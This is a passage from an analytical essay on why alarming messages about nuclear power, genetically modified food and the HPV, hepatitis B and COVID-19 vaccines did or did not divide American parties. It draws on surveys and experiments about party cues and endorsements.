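Kahan and colleagues contrast the public fears that crippled the American nuclear industry in the 1980s with the pride that helped make nuclear energy France's main source of power. France kept its reactors, although Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that 97 percent of French people knew about Three Mile Island and only 13 percent thought their country was immune from such an accident.

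This suggests that the meaning people attach to a technology can matter more than whether they think it is dangerous. But the two countries differed in cost as well as national pride. American utilities built one-of-a-kind reactors under changing regulations, which kept costs high, while France avoided much of that expense. American opinion was also not especially hostile in the long run. In an 18-country survey in 2005, only South Korea was more favorable to nuclear power than the United States. The American industry's weakness is therefore due in good part to cost, and the comparison with France is weaker evidence about fear than it first appears.

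### Why the partisan gap stayed moderate

After decades of fear about reactors, nuclear power divides the parties far less than wind and solar power do. In Gallup's 2026 poll, the partisan gap was 59 points on wind and 49 on solar, but 10 on nuclear power, the smallest for any of the six energy sources in the survey. Pew found that 65 percent of Republicans wanted the country to give renewable energy priority over fossil fuels in 2020, but only 28 percent did by 2026. No protest movement had warned of a comparable disaster from solar power. The split over wind and solar coincided with a few years of conflict between party leaders, in which Biden subsidized both and Trump attacked them and cut the subsidies.

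The leaders of the 1970s protests probably had some lasting influence. Most of them were on the left, and conservatives favor nuclear power more than liberals do, as one would expect if liberals had trusted the leaders and conservatives had reacted against them. But conservatives might have favored nuclear power anyway, as cultural cognition would predict, and the polls can't separate the two explanations.

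Despite the protests, the parties in Washington never divided clearly over nuclear power. Many Democrats in Congress backed it when the movement was at its height, and politicians in both parties back it now. The parties also had less to fight about after the 1970s, because utilities stopped ordering reactors. For decades, few politicians had to vote for or against an expensive new reactor, and voters had little reason to learn where their party stood.

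## Why genetically modified food did not divide the American parties

After decades of warnings, the American parties are moderately divided over nuclear power, but they are hardly divided over genetically modified (GM) food. GM food comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered. American farmers began growing GM crops widely in the mid-1990s, mostly varieties that resist pests or survive weedkiller. GM crops now make up more than 90 percent of the country's soybeans, corn, cotton and canola. Opponents spoke of "Frankenfoods" and "mutant fruit", and warned of harm to health and the environment. In 2016 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no persuasive evidence of either.

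Ordinary liberals and conservatives were about equally wary of GM food, according to Josh Rosenau of the National Center for Science Education. His *When Is A War on Science Partisan?* discusses an essay by the journalist Will Saletan, who accused the food's opponents of waging "a leftist war on science". Saletan told Rosenau that he meant the most vocal campaigners, not the public. Rosenau replied that left-leaning leaders don't make a dispute partisan when the public's concern is spread across left and right.

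### Worry without a partisan gap

In 2014 Pew asked 2,002 adults whether GM food was safe to eat. Fifty-seven percent thought it generally unsafe, while 88 percent of the scientists Pew surveyed thought it safe. Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues* found no significant difference by party or ideology. The same survey covered 21 other subjects. Political views strongly predicted opinion on climate change and a handful of energy issues, but not on most of the rest (Mervis 2015, *Politics doesn't always rule*).

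Two years later, Pew Research Center asked 1,480 adults how GM food compared with other food. In its report, *The New Food Fights* (2016), 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats thought GM food was worse for health. A survey of that size could miss a real gap of 5 or 6 points, but not one as wide as the gap on climate change. Age mattered more than party. Among adults under 30, 48 percent thought GM food was worse, compared with 29 percent of those 65 and over.

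Pew Research Center's *Public Perspectives on Food Risks* (2018), a survey of 2,537 adults, found that Republicans and Democrats still held broadly similar views on GM food even as worry rose. Overall, 49 percent thought GM food was worse for health, 10 points more than in 2016. The share rose from 29 to 52 percent among people who knew least about science and hardly changed among those who knew most. Women were 13 points more worried than men.

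Pew's wording may have caused some of the increase. In 2018 Pew told respondents that GM foods come from "a technique that adds genes from other organisms", which it had not mentioned in 2016. People who answered both surveys also became 10 points more negative, so a change in who took part can't be the reason. If the new description unsettled people, it apparently did so in both parties.

Americans' worry about GM food has persisted. In October 2019, 51 percent thought it was worse for health, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020). Balagtas and Bryant (2025), in *Consumer Food Insights*, pooled monthly surveys from March 2022 to November 2025 and found that only 40 percent of people in households receiving federal food assistance, and 35 percent of everyone else, agreed that GM food was safe.

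### Education did not reveal a hidden divide

Party differences on climate change are widest among educated people. A small party gap in the whole public might therefore hide a large one among people who know more about science. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for this pattern on six disputed subjects in the 2006 and 2010 General Social Surveys.

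For each topic, they estimated how well political identity, on a scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, predicted whether people's answers agreed with the scientific evidence. They then checked whether the difference between liberals and conservatives grew with general education, science courses or scores on a science test.

| Subject | People | Did political identity predict views? | The political divide widened with |
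|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | Yes | All three measures |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Yes | All three measures |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | Yes | General education, science courses |
| Climate change | 141 | Yes | Science courses, science test |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | No | None |
| GM food | 835 | No | None |

The climate result comes from very few people, although many other studies agree with it. The GM food data are only from 2006, before the main campaigns for labels, and come from a question about willingness to eat the food, which doesn't measure worries about the environment. More conservative people were slightly less willing to eat it, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. If left-leaning campaigners had polarized the public, liberals should have been less willing to eat it than conservatives.

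Rosenau's simpler count from the same 2006 survey gave a similar result, with about one in three liberals and one in three conservatives refusing to eat GM food. Among people who prayed daily, 38 percent refused, compared with 18 percent of those who prayed less often. But Drummond and Fischhoff found no significant link with religious fundamentalism after accounting for education and other differences, so the connection with religion is uncertain.

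Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people may be better at defending their side's beliefs, more confident in them, or more likely to know which side their community has taken. Only the last readily explains why education widened the divide over evolution but not over GM food, because neither party had a position on GM food for educated people to learn.

Kahan's surveys contain a faint hint of the pattern seen on climate change. In a 2013 post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he compared the two cultural groups that usually disagree about environmental risks, in a sample of 2,000 adults. The difference between them on GM food grew a little with science literacy, but in both groups people who knew more science were less worried. In a separate analysis, Kahan found that favorable views of science went with less concern about GM crops mainly among people on the right. A divide could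 perhaps develop from this, with pro-science conservatives on one side, but the effects he found were small.

### Polling people who have no opinion

Kahan doesn't regard most of these polls as valid, because a survey can only measure attitudes that people already have. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he argues that ordinary Americans have no opinions on GM foods and "just eat them in humongous quantities". When asked how dangerous these foods are, they spread their answers almost evenly across the scale, which he takes to be noise. He criticized Pew for publicizing the contrast between the public's views and scientists' as if it revealed a real public conflict.

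If Kahan is right, the lack of a partisan gap is weaker evidence that alarmist advocacy doesn't polarize people, because two groups answering at random will give the same average answer whatever campaigners have told them.

Other surveys support much of his case. William Hallman of Rutgers University surveyed 1,148 adults in 2013. According to the National Research Council's *Public Engagement on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2015), a quarter of them had not known that GM food existed, and 66 percent had never talked about it with anyone. Only 43 percent knew that supermarkets sold it. When Hallman asked about food labels, only 7 percent mentioned genetic modification unprompted, as Kahan reports in another Cultural Cognition Project post. McFadden and Lusk, in *What consumers don't know about genetically modified food*, found that almost as many people wanted mandatory labels on food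 containing DNA, which includes nearly all food, as on GM food.

But the answers do reflect some real opinion. In 2016, Pew let people say they were unsure, and only 26 percent did. Half of those who had heard a lot about GM food thought it was worse for health, compared with 20 percent of those who had heard nothing. Some people also acted on their views. Among those who cared a great deal about the issue, 74 percent had bought food labeled GMO-free, compared with 26 percent of those who cared little or not at all.

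A minority of Americans does have real opinions about genetically modified food, and a partisan gap should be easiest to find among them. Yet this group included 16 percent of Republicans and 16 percent of Democrats. Kahan's objection therefore doesn't account for the lack of a gap in this group, but it does affect how to interpret the lack of one among everyone else. Most Republicans and Democrats had never taken sides, rather than having considered the subject and agreed. A party leader might still persuade them to take sides, and the same might happen with other unfamiliar technologies, possibly including AI.

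### The fight over labels

Campaigners tried to make GM food a political issue, mainly through state ballot measures that would have required labels. In November 2012, 51 percent of California voters rejected one, and 60 percent voted for Barack Obama in the same election. Even if every supporter of labeling had also voted for Obama, about one in five of his voters must have opposed it. Washington, another Democratic state, narrowly rejected a similar measure a year later.

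These votes don't rule out a partisan effect from the campaigns. Labeling did better in liberal coastal counties such as San Francisco than in the farming counties of California's Central Valley, which could reflect party, the interests of farmers or both. Voters were also judging a regulation, which food companies had spent heavily to defeat, rather than the safety of the food. Even if the campaign divided Californians by party, Pew found no partisan gap nationally in 2014 or 2016.

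State politicians didn't divide neatly by party either. Maine's Republican governor, Paul LePage, signed a labeling law in January 2014 that would take effect once neighboring states passed similar laws. Vermont's Democratic governor, Peter Shumlin, signed one without that condition a few months later.

On the day Washington State voted, Kahan predicted that agribusiness would soon get Congress to require an "essentially meaningless label" and override the states. He thought companies wanted to save the cost of fighting state campaigns and to prevent one of those campaigns from starting a national culture conflict. In 2016 Congress overrode the states with a law that let companies provide the information through a code that shoppers had to scan. Many Democrats voted against it as too weak, but it passed with votes from both parties and Obama signed it. The law ended the state campaigns, which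 had been the most likely way for voters to learn that the issue had two sides.

### Why the warnings did not become partisan

Low attention can only be part of the explanation. In Zaller's model, attentive voters should divide first, but the voters who cared most about GM food were equally common in both parties.

Worry about GM food also comes from sources that have little to do with politics. Kahan built a "scaredy-cat" scale from people's fear of unrelated dangers such as carjackings, elevator crashes and children drowning in pools. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he reports that the scale modestly predicted worry about GM food, while political outlook didn't predict it at all. Rosenau thinks many people, whatever their politics, find it disgusting to put one species' genes into another. This helps explain why Republicans and Democrats started out equally worried about GM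 food, but it wouldn't have kept them that way. The parties were also equally worried about global warming in 1990 and later divided over it.

Labels, the proposed remedy, would have cost voters far less than a carbon tax, and Republicans have no general objection to food regulation, so conservatives would have had little cause for solution aversion. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Split on How Safe our Food Is*, 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement thought it was the government's role to keep food safe. Organized opposition to labels was still strong, and agribusiness had as much reason to fight them as fossil fuel companies had to fight Kyoto, so corporate opposition to a remedy doesn't by itself divide voters by party.

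Of the possible explanations, the lack of clear party cues fits the evidence best. No president or presidential candidate made GM food a central cause, and no party leader built a campaign on opposing it. Clinton and Gore, by contrast, made global warming a central cause. Other questions about food do divide people sharply when they involve climate change. In a 2024 survey described in Purdue University's *Most consumers lack familiarity with U.S. farm bill now under consideration*, 70 percent of liberals but 31 percent of conservatives thought eating less meat was better for the environment. Most people in both groups thought local food was better for the environment.

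The Psychologist describes research that supports the same conclusion. People's knowledge predicted how extreme their attitudes were toward GM food, but not toward climate change. The researchers suggest that once an issue is polarized, people follow their political group regardless of what they know.

Campaigners may have had no influence on anyone. Rosenau reasons that groups like Greenpeace either persuade conservatives and liberals equally well or persuade hardly anybody, and he finds the second far more plausible. But people can also pick up a warning without knowing who issued it, as when a shopper sees "GMO-free" on a box and learns that GM ingredients may be something to avoid.

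Similar warnings about GM food had a very different result in Europe. Governments there stopped approving new GM crops for several years from the late 1990s, and in 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited crops must face the same regulation as other GM crops. Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, compares the polarization of European opinion on GM food to that of American opinion on climate change. He relies on other researchers' work for this comparison. Even a bitter public conflict need not follow party lines, since voters of every party may oppose the same companies. Still, the contrast with America suggests that frightening language about GM food was not enough to cause conflict everywhere it was used. Kahan considers it an unsolved puzzle why American campaigners failed where European ones succeeded.

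### Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Republican opinion

In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an environmental lawyer and former Democrat, became Donald Trump's health secretary. His Make America Healthy Again movement warns about food additives, pesticides, vaccines and corporate influence. This gave Republican voters a prominent critic of modern food on their own side, so party cues might have made them more suspicious of GM food too.

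Opinion of the movement itself soon began to divide. Agrolatam's *Public Support Slips for MAHA Health Campaign* (2025) reports that among people who knew of the movement, the share of Democrats with a "very positive" view fell 16 points between May and August 2025, while Republicans' views hardly changed. In results from the same survey series reported in Agri-Pulse, 76 percent of very conservative people viewed the movement positively, compared with 46 percent of very liberal people.

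The food worries it champions have not clearly become Republican ones. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, asked voters in April which party they trusted more on food additives and pesticides. Democrats were chosen by 31 percent, Republicans by 27 percent and neither party by 31 percent. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) found that trust in federal health agencies had split sharply by party, but that the administration's new dietary advice was popular with supporters of both parties.

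None of these polls included a question about GM food. Balagtas and Bryant pooled surveys that did, but they combined answers from before and after Kennedy took office and did not separate Republicans from Democrats. Pew's finding that the parties held similar views dates from 2018, so Republicans may have become more worried since then. Even a clear shift would be hard to attribute to Kennedy's warnings alone, because he gave them as a member of Trump's cabinet.

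## HPV, hepatitis B and COVID-19 vaccines

A vaccine dispute can involve two alarmist messages at once, with health officials warning about the disease and critics warning about the vaccine. If frightening language alone divided the parties, vaccines that attracted similar warnings should have divided them about equally. The HPV and hepatitis B vaccines allow a comparison because both protect against sexually transmitted viruses, but the HPV vaccine caused a national political fight while the hepatitis B vaccine caused little trouble.

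### Why the HPV vaccine caused a fight

Hepatitis B can cause liver cancer, and human papillomavirus (HPV) can cause cervical cancer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended vaccinating all children against hepatitis B and all girls aged 11 and 12 against HPV. *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) argues that the public reacted differently to the two vaccines because of how people first heard about them.

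State legislatures usually let public health boards decide which vaccines children need to attend school. The boards followed the CDC's advice on hepatitis B, and according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *HPV Vaccine*, most parents learned about the vaccine from their pediatrician. Interest groups had little influence over the boards, so they had little reason to start a public argument. At the height of the fight over the HPV vaccine, more than 90 percent of 13- and 14-year-olds had received the hepatitis B vaccine.

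The first HPV vaccine, Gardasil, was introduced differently because of two decisions by its maker, Merck. One was to ask for fast-track approval, which regulators could justify only for women, since only they faced cervical cancer. As a result, the vaccine approved in 2006 protected against a sexually transmitted infection but would be given only to girls. Newspapers and magazines ran headlines such as "The Slut Shot".

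Merck also paid for a national campaign to get state legislatures to require the vaccine for school. The campaign worked through Women in Government, a group that Kahan and Landrum describe as well known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Some critics suspected that Merck was hurrying to dominate the market before a rival vaccine arrived. In 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered schools to require the vaccine. Reporters then discovered that Merck had contributed to Perry's campaign. The legislature overturned the order, and Merck stopped lobbying.

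By then the two sides were easy to recognize, with women's groups lobbying for the mandates and traditional religious groups lobbying against them. About two dozen states considered a mandate, but by late 2010 only Virginia and the District of Columbia had passed one. Virginia did so after Merck agreed to make the vaccine there.

Kahan and Landrum think Merck could have avoided all this by waiting. Regulators approved the vaccine for boys in 2009, and health boards could then have added it to their lists as they had with hepatitis B.

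### What else differed between the two vaccines

Two cases can't establish a cause when they differ in several ways, and the hepatitis B and HPV vaccines differ in more ways than Kahan and Landrum acknowledge. Kahan and Landrum date the approval of the hepatitis B vaccine to the late 1990s, only a few years before Gardasil. But CIDRAP's *Universal Hepatitis B Vaccination at Birth* (2025), a review from an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, dates the recommendation to vaccinate all infants to 1991. That was 15 years before Gardasil, when people's views on many issues followed party lines much less closely.

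The two vaccines are also given at different ages. Parents can accept the hepatitis B vaccine for a newborn without thinking about the child's sex life, and it is useful immediately because a mother can infect her baby. The HPV vaccine works only if a girl receives it before she is exposed to the virus, so officials would have recommended it for 11- and 12-year-olds whatever Merck did. Including boys might have softened the argument about promiscuity but would hardly have prevented it.

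Some objections to the mandate had little to do with party. In *Barriers and facilitators to HPV vaccination of young women in high-income countries*, an American policymaker and a pediatrician object that schools should require vaccines only against diseases that spread in classrooms. This explains little of the contrast with hepatitis B, which doesn't spread easily in classrooms either. Distrust of drug companies may explain more. *How Did We Get Here* cites a 2007 poll in which 70 percent of Americans agreed that these companies put profits ahead of people, and critics pointed out that Merck had also made Vioxx, a painkiller it had withdrawn over heart risks. Most strongly Democratic states didn't pass mandates, and in New Mexico a Democratic governor, Bill Richardson, vetoed one, which suggests that the dispute wasn't purely partisan.

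The hepatitis B vaccine also had fierce critics. The House Committee on Government Reform's *Hepatitis B Vaccine* (1999) records a hearing, chaired by the Florida Republican John Mica, on whether the vaccine was "helping or hurting public health". Pew Charitable Trusts' *Critics Question Safety of Hepatitis B Vaccine* (1999) calls it the first federal hearing on vaccine safety in over ten years. Michael Belkin, a witness whose baby daughter had died, said that if the CDC had recommended the vaccine without proof that it was safe for newborns, it had been "experimenting on babies at birth like guinea pigs". That year federal health officials and pediatricians also advised removing a mercury-based preservative from vaccines and postponing the hepatitis B dose given at birth, according to the National Academies' *Immunization Safety Review* (2002).

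These warnings were at least as frightening as those about Gardasil, and they reached Congress, but they can't have opened a wide partisan gap in vaccination. If half of all families were Republican and every unvaccinated teenager came from a Republican family, more than 80 percent of Republican teenagers would still have been vaccinated. But school requirements kept the rate high, so parents may have disagreed about the vaccine more than their children's records show.

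The mandates also complicate the comparison, because a vaccine required by a health board is still compulsory. The Texas health department required the hepatitis B vaccine for children entering kindergarten, and the Dallas Observer's *Unacceptable Risk* reports on parents who resented having no choice. Groups on the religious right had promised not to oppose the HPV vaccine unless legislatures made it compulsory. Kahan and Landrum take this as evidence that a quieter route would have worked, but solution aversion would also predict it, since these groups objected to the remedy and said so in advance.

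Rhode Island took the quieter route in 2015, adding the HPV vaccine to its school requirements through the normal administrative process. It was only the second state to require the vaccine. Other states could have done the same at any time after Merck's campaign ended, and their reluctance could mean either that the campaign had done lasting damage or that a compulsory HPV vaccine was unpopular from the start.

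### An experiment with invented experts

Kahan's experiment with fictional experts tested part of this explanation in 2007, while the dispute was still new. For *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008), 1,538 American adults rated the vaccine's risks and benefits. The researchers combined answers to seven questions into a scale from 1 to 4, on which higher scores meant more perceived risk and less perceived benefit.

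The experiment randomly assigned 254 people to answer without reading any arguments and 252 to read arguments for and against universal vaccination first. Both arguments contained a warning. The warning in favor of vaccination was that nearly half of sexually active Americans catch HPV, the leading cause of cervical cancer. The warning against it was that vaccinated girls would feel falsely secure, have more unprotected sex, and risk pregnancy and HIV, and that the vaccine might have "unanticipated and dangerous side effects".

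The other 1,032 people read the same arguments, attributed to the four fictional professors. One had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The researchers had checked with other people that each professor seemed to hold the intended values, and they made all four white men so that race and sex would not affect the results. Each professor could argue either side against any of the other three, which produced 12 pairings.

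The table shows the estimated scores of people who favored hierarchy and individual initiative and of people who favored equality and community.

| What people read | Hierarchy and individualism | Equality and community | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no named experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Like-minded expert takes the expected side, opposed expert the other | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
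| Like-minded expert takes the unexpected side, opposed expert the other | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Both experts equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

The arguments alone, one warning about the vaccine and the other about the disease, made both groups more worried about the vaccine. Worry rose by 0.71 points in the first group and 0.30 in the second, which widened the gap between them. The warning about the vaccine seems to have been more persuasive, even among people inclined to favor vaccination.

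Changing the speakers mattered at least as much. The gap was five times as wide when each expert took the side people would expect from his values as when the experts swapped sides. The wording was identical, so the tone of the arguments can't explain this difference. Kahan made a stronger claim in *Cultural Cognition Project Study Sheds Light on Reactions to HPV Vaccine* (2010), saying that the identity of the source matters more than "the emotional resonances of the information alone". But the experiment didn't compare calm and frightening versions of the arguments, so it can't show whether tone or the speaker's identity matters more.

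The estimates are also less certain than the table suggests. Only about 86 people saw each pairing, and the researchers used a statistical model of all 12 pairings to estimate how people would react to experts at the extremes. Swapping the experts reduced the gap by 0.67 points, with a margin of error of about 0.47, so the true reduction could be anything from a quarter of the gap to all of it. And the experiment sorted people by cultural outlook, which overlaps with party but isn't the same.

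Few real debates have experts who swap sides. In *Cultural Advocacy and the HPV Vaccine*, a blog post about the experiment, Kahan (2007) thought it more realistic to hope that people will see someone who shares their values "vouch" for an unexpected position. His example was Perry, who had surprised other conservatives by ordering the mandate. But the estimated gap was 0.50 when readers were equally close to both experts, hardly smaller than the 0.57 without any experts. Perry's endorsement also failed in practice, because Merck's money gave conservatives a reason to discount it.

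### How news of controversy affected support

People may also react to a dispute without knowing which side their own group is on. In the summer of 2009, when HPV was rarely in the news, Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues gave 598 American adults one of two short news items about a proposed school requirement for HPV vaccination (*Controversy Undermines Support For State Mandates On The Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, 2010). In one, politicians and medical experts supported the requirement. The other had a different headline and closing sentences, which reported that they disagreed but didn't give the opponents' reasons.

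Support for the requirement was 37.3 percent among people who read about agreement and 22.8 percent among those who read about controversy. The difference was large even though the message made no frightening claims about HPV or the vaccine. The result shows that a public fight can make a policy less popular, but it doesn't show that the fight divides the parties, because Gollust and colleagues didn't report whether Republicans and Democrats reacted differently. They also couldn't separate the effect of political opposition from that of medical opposition, and doubts among doctors are a sensible reason to hesitate.

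Support for vaccines in general was the same in both groups. Erika Fowler and Sarah Gollust later found some signs of wider damage, described in The Society Pages' *The Harm Done by Media Coverage of Political Disputes* (2015). In their experiment, news of a political conflict over HPV reduced support for vaccination among people who were new to the story, though the statistical evidence for this was marginal. News of a medical dispute did not have that effect. They also found that people had less confidence in doctors and government in states where more of the coverage was about political conflict. Heavier coverage without political conflict went along with more support for the vaccine, so publicity alone doesn't seem to have been the problem.

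### COVID-19 divided the parties within months

The warnings about COVID-19 in March 2020 were as alarming as any in modern public health, and at first Democrats and Republicans responded almost identically. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports that 89 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans approved of canceling large gatherings. By the fall, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, a much smaller share than among Democrats.

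Americans' plans to get a COVID-19 vaccine were already strongly linked to party in May and June 2020, about half a year before regulators authorized the first one, according to *Why are some people reluctant to be vaccinated for COVID-19?* In *How political leaders could persuade more Americans to get a COVID-19 vaccination* (Anchorage Daily News, 2020), a researcher who surveyed 4,998 adults between April and December writes that people's plans were volatile and shifted as party leaders disagreed. *Demographic Differences in Compliance with COVID-19 Vaccination Timing and Completion Guidelines* cites research in which Republicans' intentions to get vaccinated declined while Democrats' stayed steady.

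The partisan gap was very wide once vaccines were available. In spring 2021, Baxter-King and colleagues surveyed 7,249 people who had not yet had a dose, and 79 percent of the Democrats and 45 percent of the Republicans said they were likely to get one. Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* that 91 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans were vaccinated by October. By early that fall, they add, COVID-19 death rates in counties that had voted heavily for Donald Trump were nearly three times those in counties that had voted heavily for Joe Biden. Differences in age and health care probably explain some of the difference in death rates.

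Party cues are an obvious explanation, but the cues about the vaccine were mixed. Trump was president while companies developed it, and he later claimed credit for their speed. If Republicans had simply followed him on the vaccine, they should have been its strongest supporters. Cues about the disease were more consistent. Larsen and colleagues write that Republican leaders often played down the danger of COVID-19 while spreading false claims about the vaccine's dangers. Someone who thinks a disease is mild has little reason to accept a new vaccine against it.

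### Trials of endorsements by politicians

In October 2020, Baxter-King and colleagues tested whether endorsements changed people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They asked 14,946 adults to imagine a free, safe and effective vaccine with only a few mild side effects, and told some of them that a particular person or organization had endorsed it. Trump's endorsement lowered the share who said they would probably get the vaccine by 9 percentage points overall. It made Democrats less willing to get vaccinated and strong Republicans more willing.

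This is unusually direct evidence that a party cue can polarize people without alarm, because every version described the vaccine in the same reassuring terms. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised intentions to get vaccinated by 5.5 points, with no clear difference by party. When Trump and Fauci endorsed the vaccine together, the polarizing effect disappeared. If Trump had won reelection that November and kept promoting the vaccine as president, more of the resistance might have come from Democrats.

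After Trump left office, the practical problem was persuading Republicans to get vaccinated. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu and colleagues, 2021), 1,480 Republicans saw a vaccine endorsement from prominent Republicans (including a video of Trump), an endorsement from Democrats, or a neutral message. Among the unvaccinated, intentions to get vaccinated were 7.0 percent higher after the Republican endorsement than after the Democratic one, and 5.7 percent higher than after the neutral message. Most of the difference between the two endorsements therefore came from the Republican one raising intentions. But there was also some backlash, since Republicans who saw the Democratic endorsement were less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated.

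The effect seems to have depended on what people thought their party's politicians wanted. James Druckman, one of the researchers, says in Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans?* (2021) that people followed the Republican cues because "they would do what they were told".

Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, tested videos of Trump and a medical expert on 387 Trump voters who were not fully vaccinated. Of those who saw no video, 35 percent said they would refuse the vaccine, compared with 34 percent of those who watched a former CDC director explain five facts about it and 24 percent of those who watched Trump recommend it on Fox News. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the two videos differed in content as well as speaker.

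Results became less encouraging as the people most willing to be vaccinated left the samples. In the spring of 2021, Baxter-King and colleagues tested eight endorsements, including Trump's, on people who remained unvaccinated. None clearly raised people's intention to get vaccinated on average. Biden's endorsement lowered it by about 10 points and Barack Obama's by about 11, with little difference by party. An April 2021 trial, *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, found only weak support for using a Trump endorsement and suggests that people's views had become harder to change by then.

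Larsen and colleagues measured actual vaccinations instead of intentions. In October 2021 they made a 27-second advertisement from Trump's remarks on Fox News and spent just under $100,000 showing it on YouTube. They showed it in a randomly chosen subset of Trump-leaning counties with low vaccination rates. The advertisement ran 11.6 million times, most often on the Fox News channel, and reached 6 million people in 1,014 counties.

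Counties that received the campaign recorded an estimated 103 extra vaccinations on average, or about 104,000 across all of them, at a cost of roughly a dollar each. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 260 more. The effect was marginally significant, and it lost that significance when the researchers gave larger counties more weight. It appeared stronger in counties that favored Trump less heavily. That is not what we would expect if the message worked through loyalty to Trump, although people in his strongest counties may already have made up their minds.

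These trials suggest that leaders' endorsements can change some of their own voters' plans, at least before those voters settle on a view. No endorsement came close to closing a gap of about 30 points. Trump did little to publicize his support for the vaccine after leaving the White House, so the trials tested a cue that Republicans rarely encountered against more common ones.

### Fear of the disease and fear of the vaccine

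Baxter-King and colleagues found no sign that further warnings about COVID-19 widened the partisan gap over vaccination, as they should have if alarm about the disease had driven Republicans away from the vaccine. In September 2021 they told some unvaccinated people, for example, that more than 90 percent of Americans hospitalized with COVID-19 were unvaccinated and that the new Delta variant was as contagious as chicken pox. In late 2022 they warned vaccinated people of another winter surge and mentioned severe disease, long-term complications and death. The second message raised intentions to get a booster by more than 8 points, and people in both parties responded similarly.

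Baxter-King and colleagues found no significant difference by party across their five experiments with such information, but in two of them they couldn't rule out a difference of 10 points. The warnings were also factual and brief, and the people who read them had already lived through more than a year of argument about the pandemic.

Fear of the vaccine explains more of the gap. In Robertson and colleagues' experiment, Trump's clip made his voters think the vaccine was safer and more effective, but it didn't make them more afraid of the disease or change whether they thought COVID-19 was a hoax. *Safety Messaging Boosts Parental Vaccination Intention for Children Ages 5–11* found that a short reassurance about safety raised Republican parents' average intention score from 1.10 to 3.13, slightly above that of Democratic parents, whose score hardly changed. An effect that large is hard to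 believe when most other messages have moved people by a few points. Still, the direction suggests that many Republican parents were worried about side effects, and not only expressing party loyalty.

Many Republicans discounted a warning about the virus and believed one about the vaccine, while Democrats did the reverse, so these results don't fit the idea that Republicans resist alarm in general. Both warnings were frightening, so the speakers can explain the pattern better than the tone can. Republicans mostly heard the warning about the vaccine from their own side and the warning about the virus from officials their leaders had begun to criticize. The remedies may also have contributed, since masks, closures and vaccine requirements restricted freedom in ways conservatives particularly dislike. But in June 2021, when Baxter-King and colleagues told unvaccinated people that a restaurant,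 a sports event or a trip would require vaccination, willingness to get vaccinated mostly rose a little, and the requirements didn't consistently divide the parties.

Party leaders have also criticized vaccines. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes two studies conducted after the 2016 election, by which time Trump had posted warnings about childhood vaccines on Twitter. In a survey of 518 people, Trump voters were more hesitant about vaccines than others, but the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for conservatism and belief in conspiracy theories. In an experiment with 316 people, Trump's supporters became more hesitant after reading his warnings than after reading his tweets about golf. The warnings combined a frightening claim with a trusted speaker, so either could have caused the change.

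### Childhood vaccines by 2026

In 2014 surveys in Oregon and New Hampshire, Democrats were the most likely to say they trusted scientists for information about vaccines, and Tea Party supporters were the least likely. This contradicted a popular belief before the pandemic that liberals were the ones who distrusted vaccines. The later division over COVID-19 therefore partly grew out of earlier differences, although these hadn't kept supporters of either party from vaccinating their children.

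The partisan difference now extends beyond COVID-19. *Vaccine communication*, a 2026 review, concludes that vaccination has become "a distinctly politicized issue in the United States" and that party predicts confidence in vaccines and whether people get them. People also tend to discuss vaccines with others who share their politics, which could sustain the difference even when politicians aren't talking about vaccines.

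Even the hepatitis B vaccine has become part of national politics. In December 2025, CIDRAP's *Vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B saves lives* reported that a federal advisory committee handpicked by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. planned to stop recommending a dose for every newborn. On May 29, 2026, an executive order told the CDC and the committee to bring the childhood schedule into line with the December decision, according to Children's Mercy's *The History of Hepatitis B Vaccines and the Importance of Universal Vaccination*. The American Academy of Pediatrics still recommends the dose at birth.

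Critics told Congress in 1999 that the hepatitis B vaccine endangered newborns, but this did not start a lasting partisan dispute. By 2025 such doubts came from a president and his health secretary, who had the power to change federal advice. If Kahan and Landrum are right about how parents normally judge vaccines, many Republicans will continue to trust their own pediatricians. If party cues are stronger, Republican parents who follow politics closely should be the first to refuse the vaccine.

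## Experiments that attach political meaning to a new risk

Most participants in experiments on climate change and COVID-19 already knew where their party stood. To study how a partisan divide begins, researchers need a risk that voters have not yet connected with either party. Kahan and various colleagues ran several such experiments, which come closest to modeling in a laboratory how the public might react to an emerging technology.

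### Zika, global warming and illegal immigration

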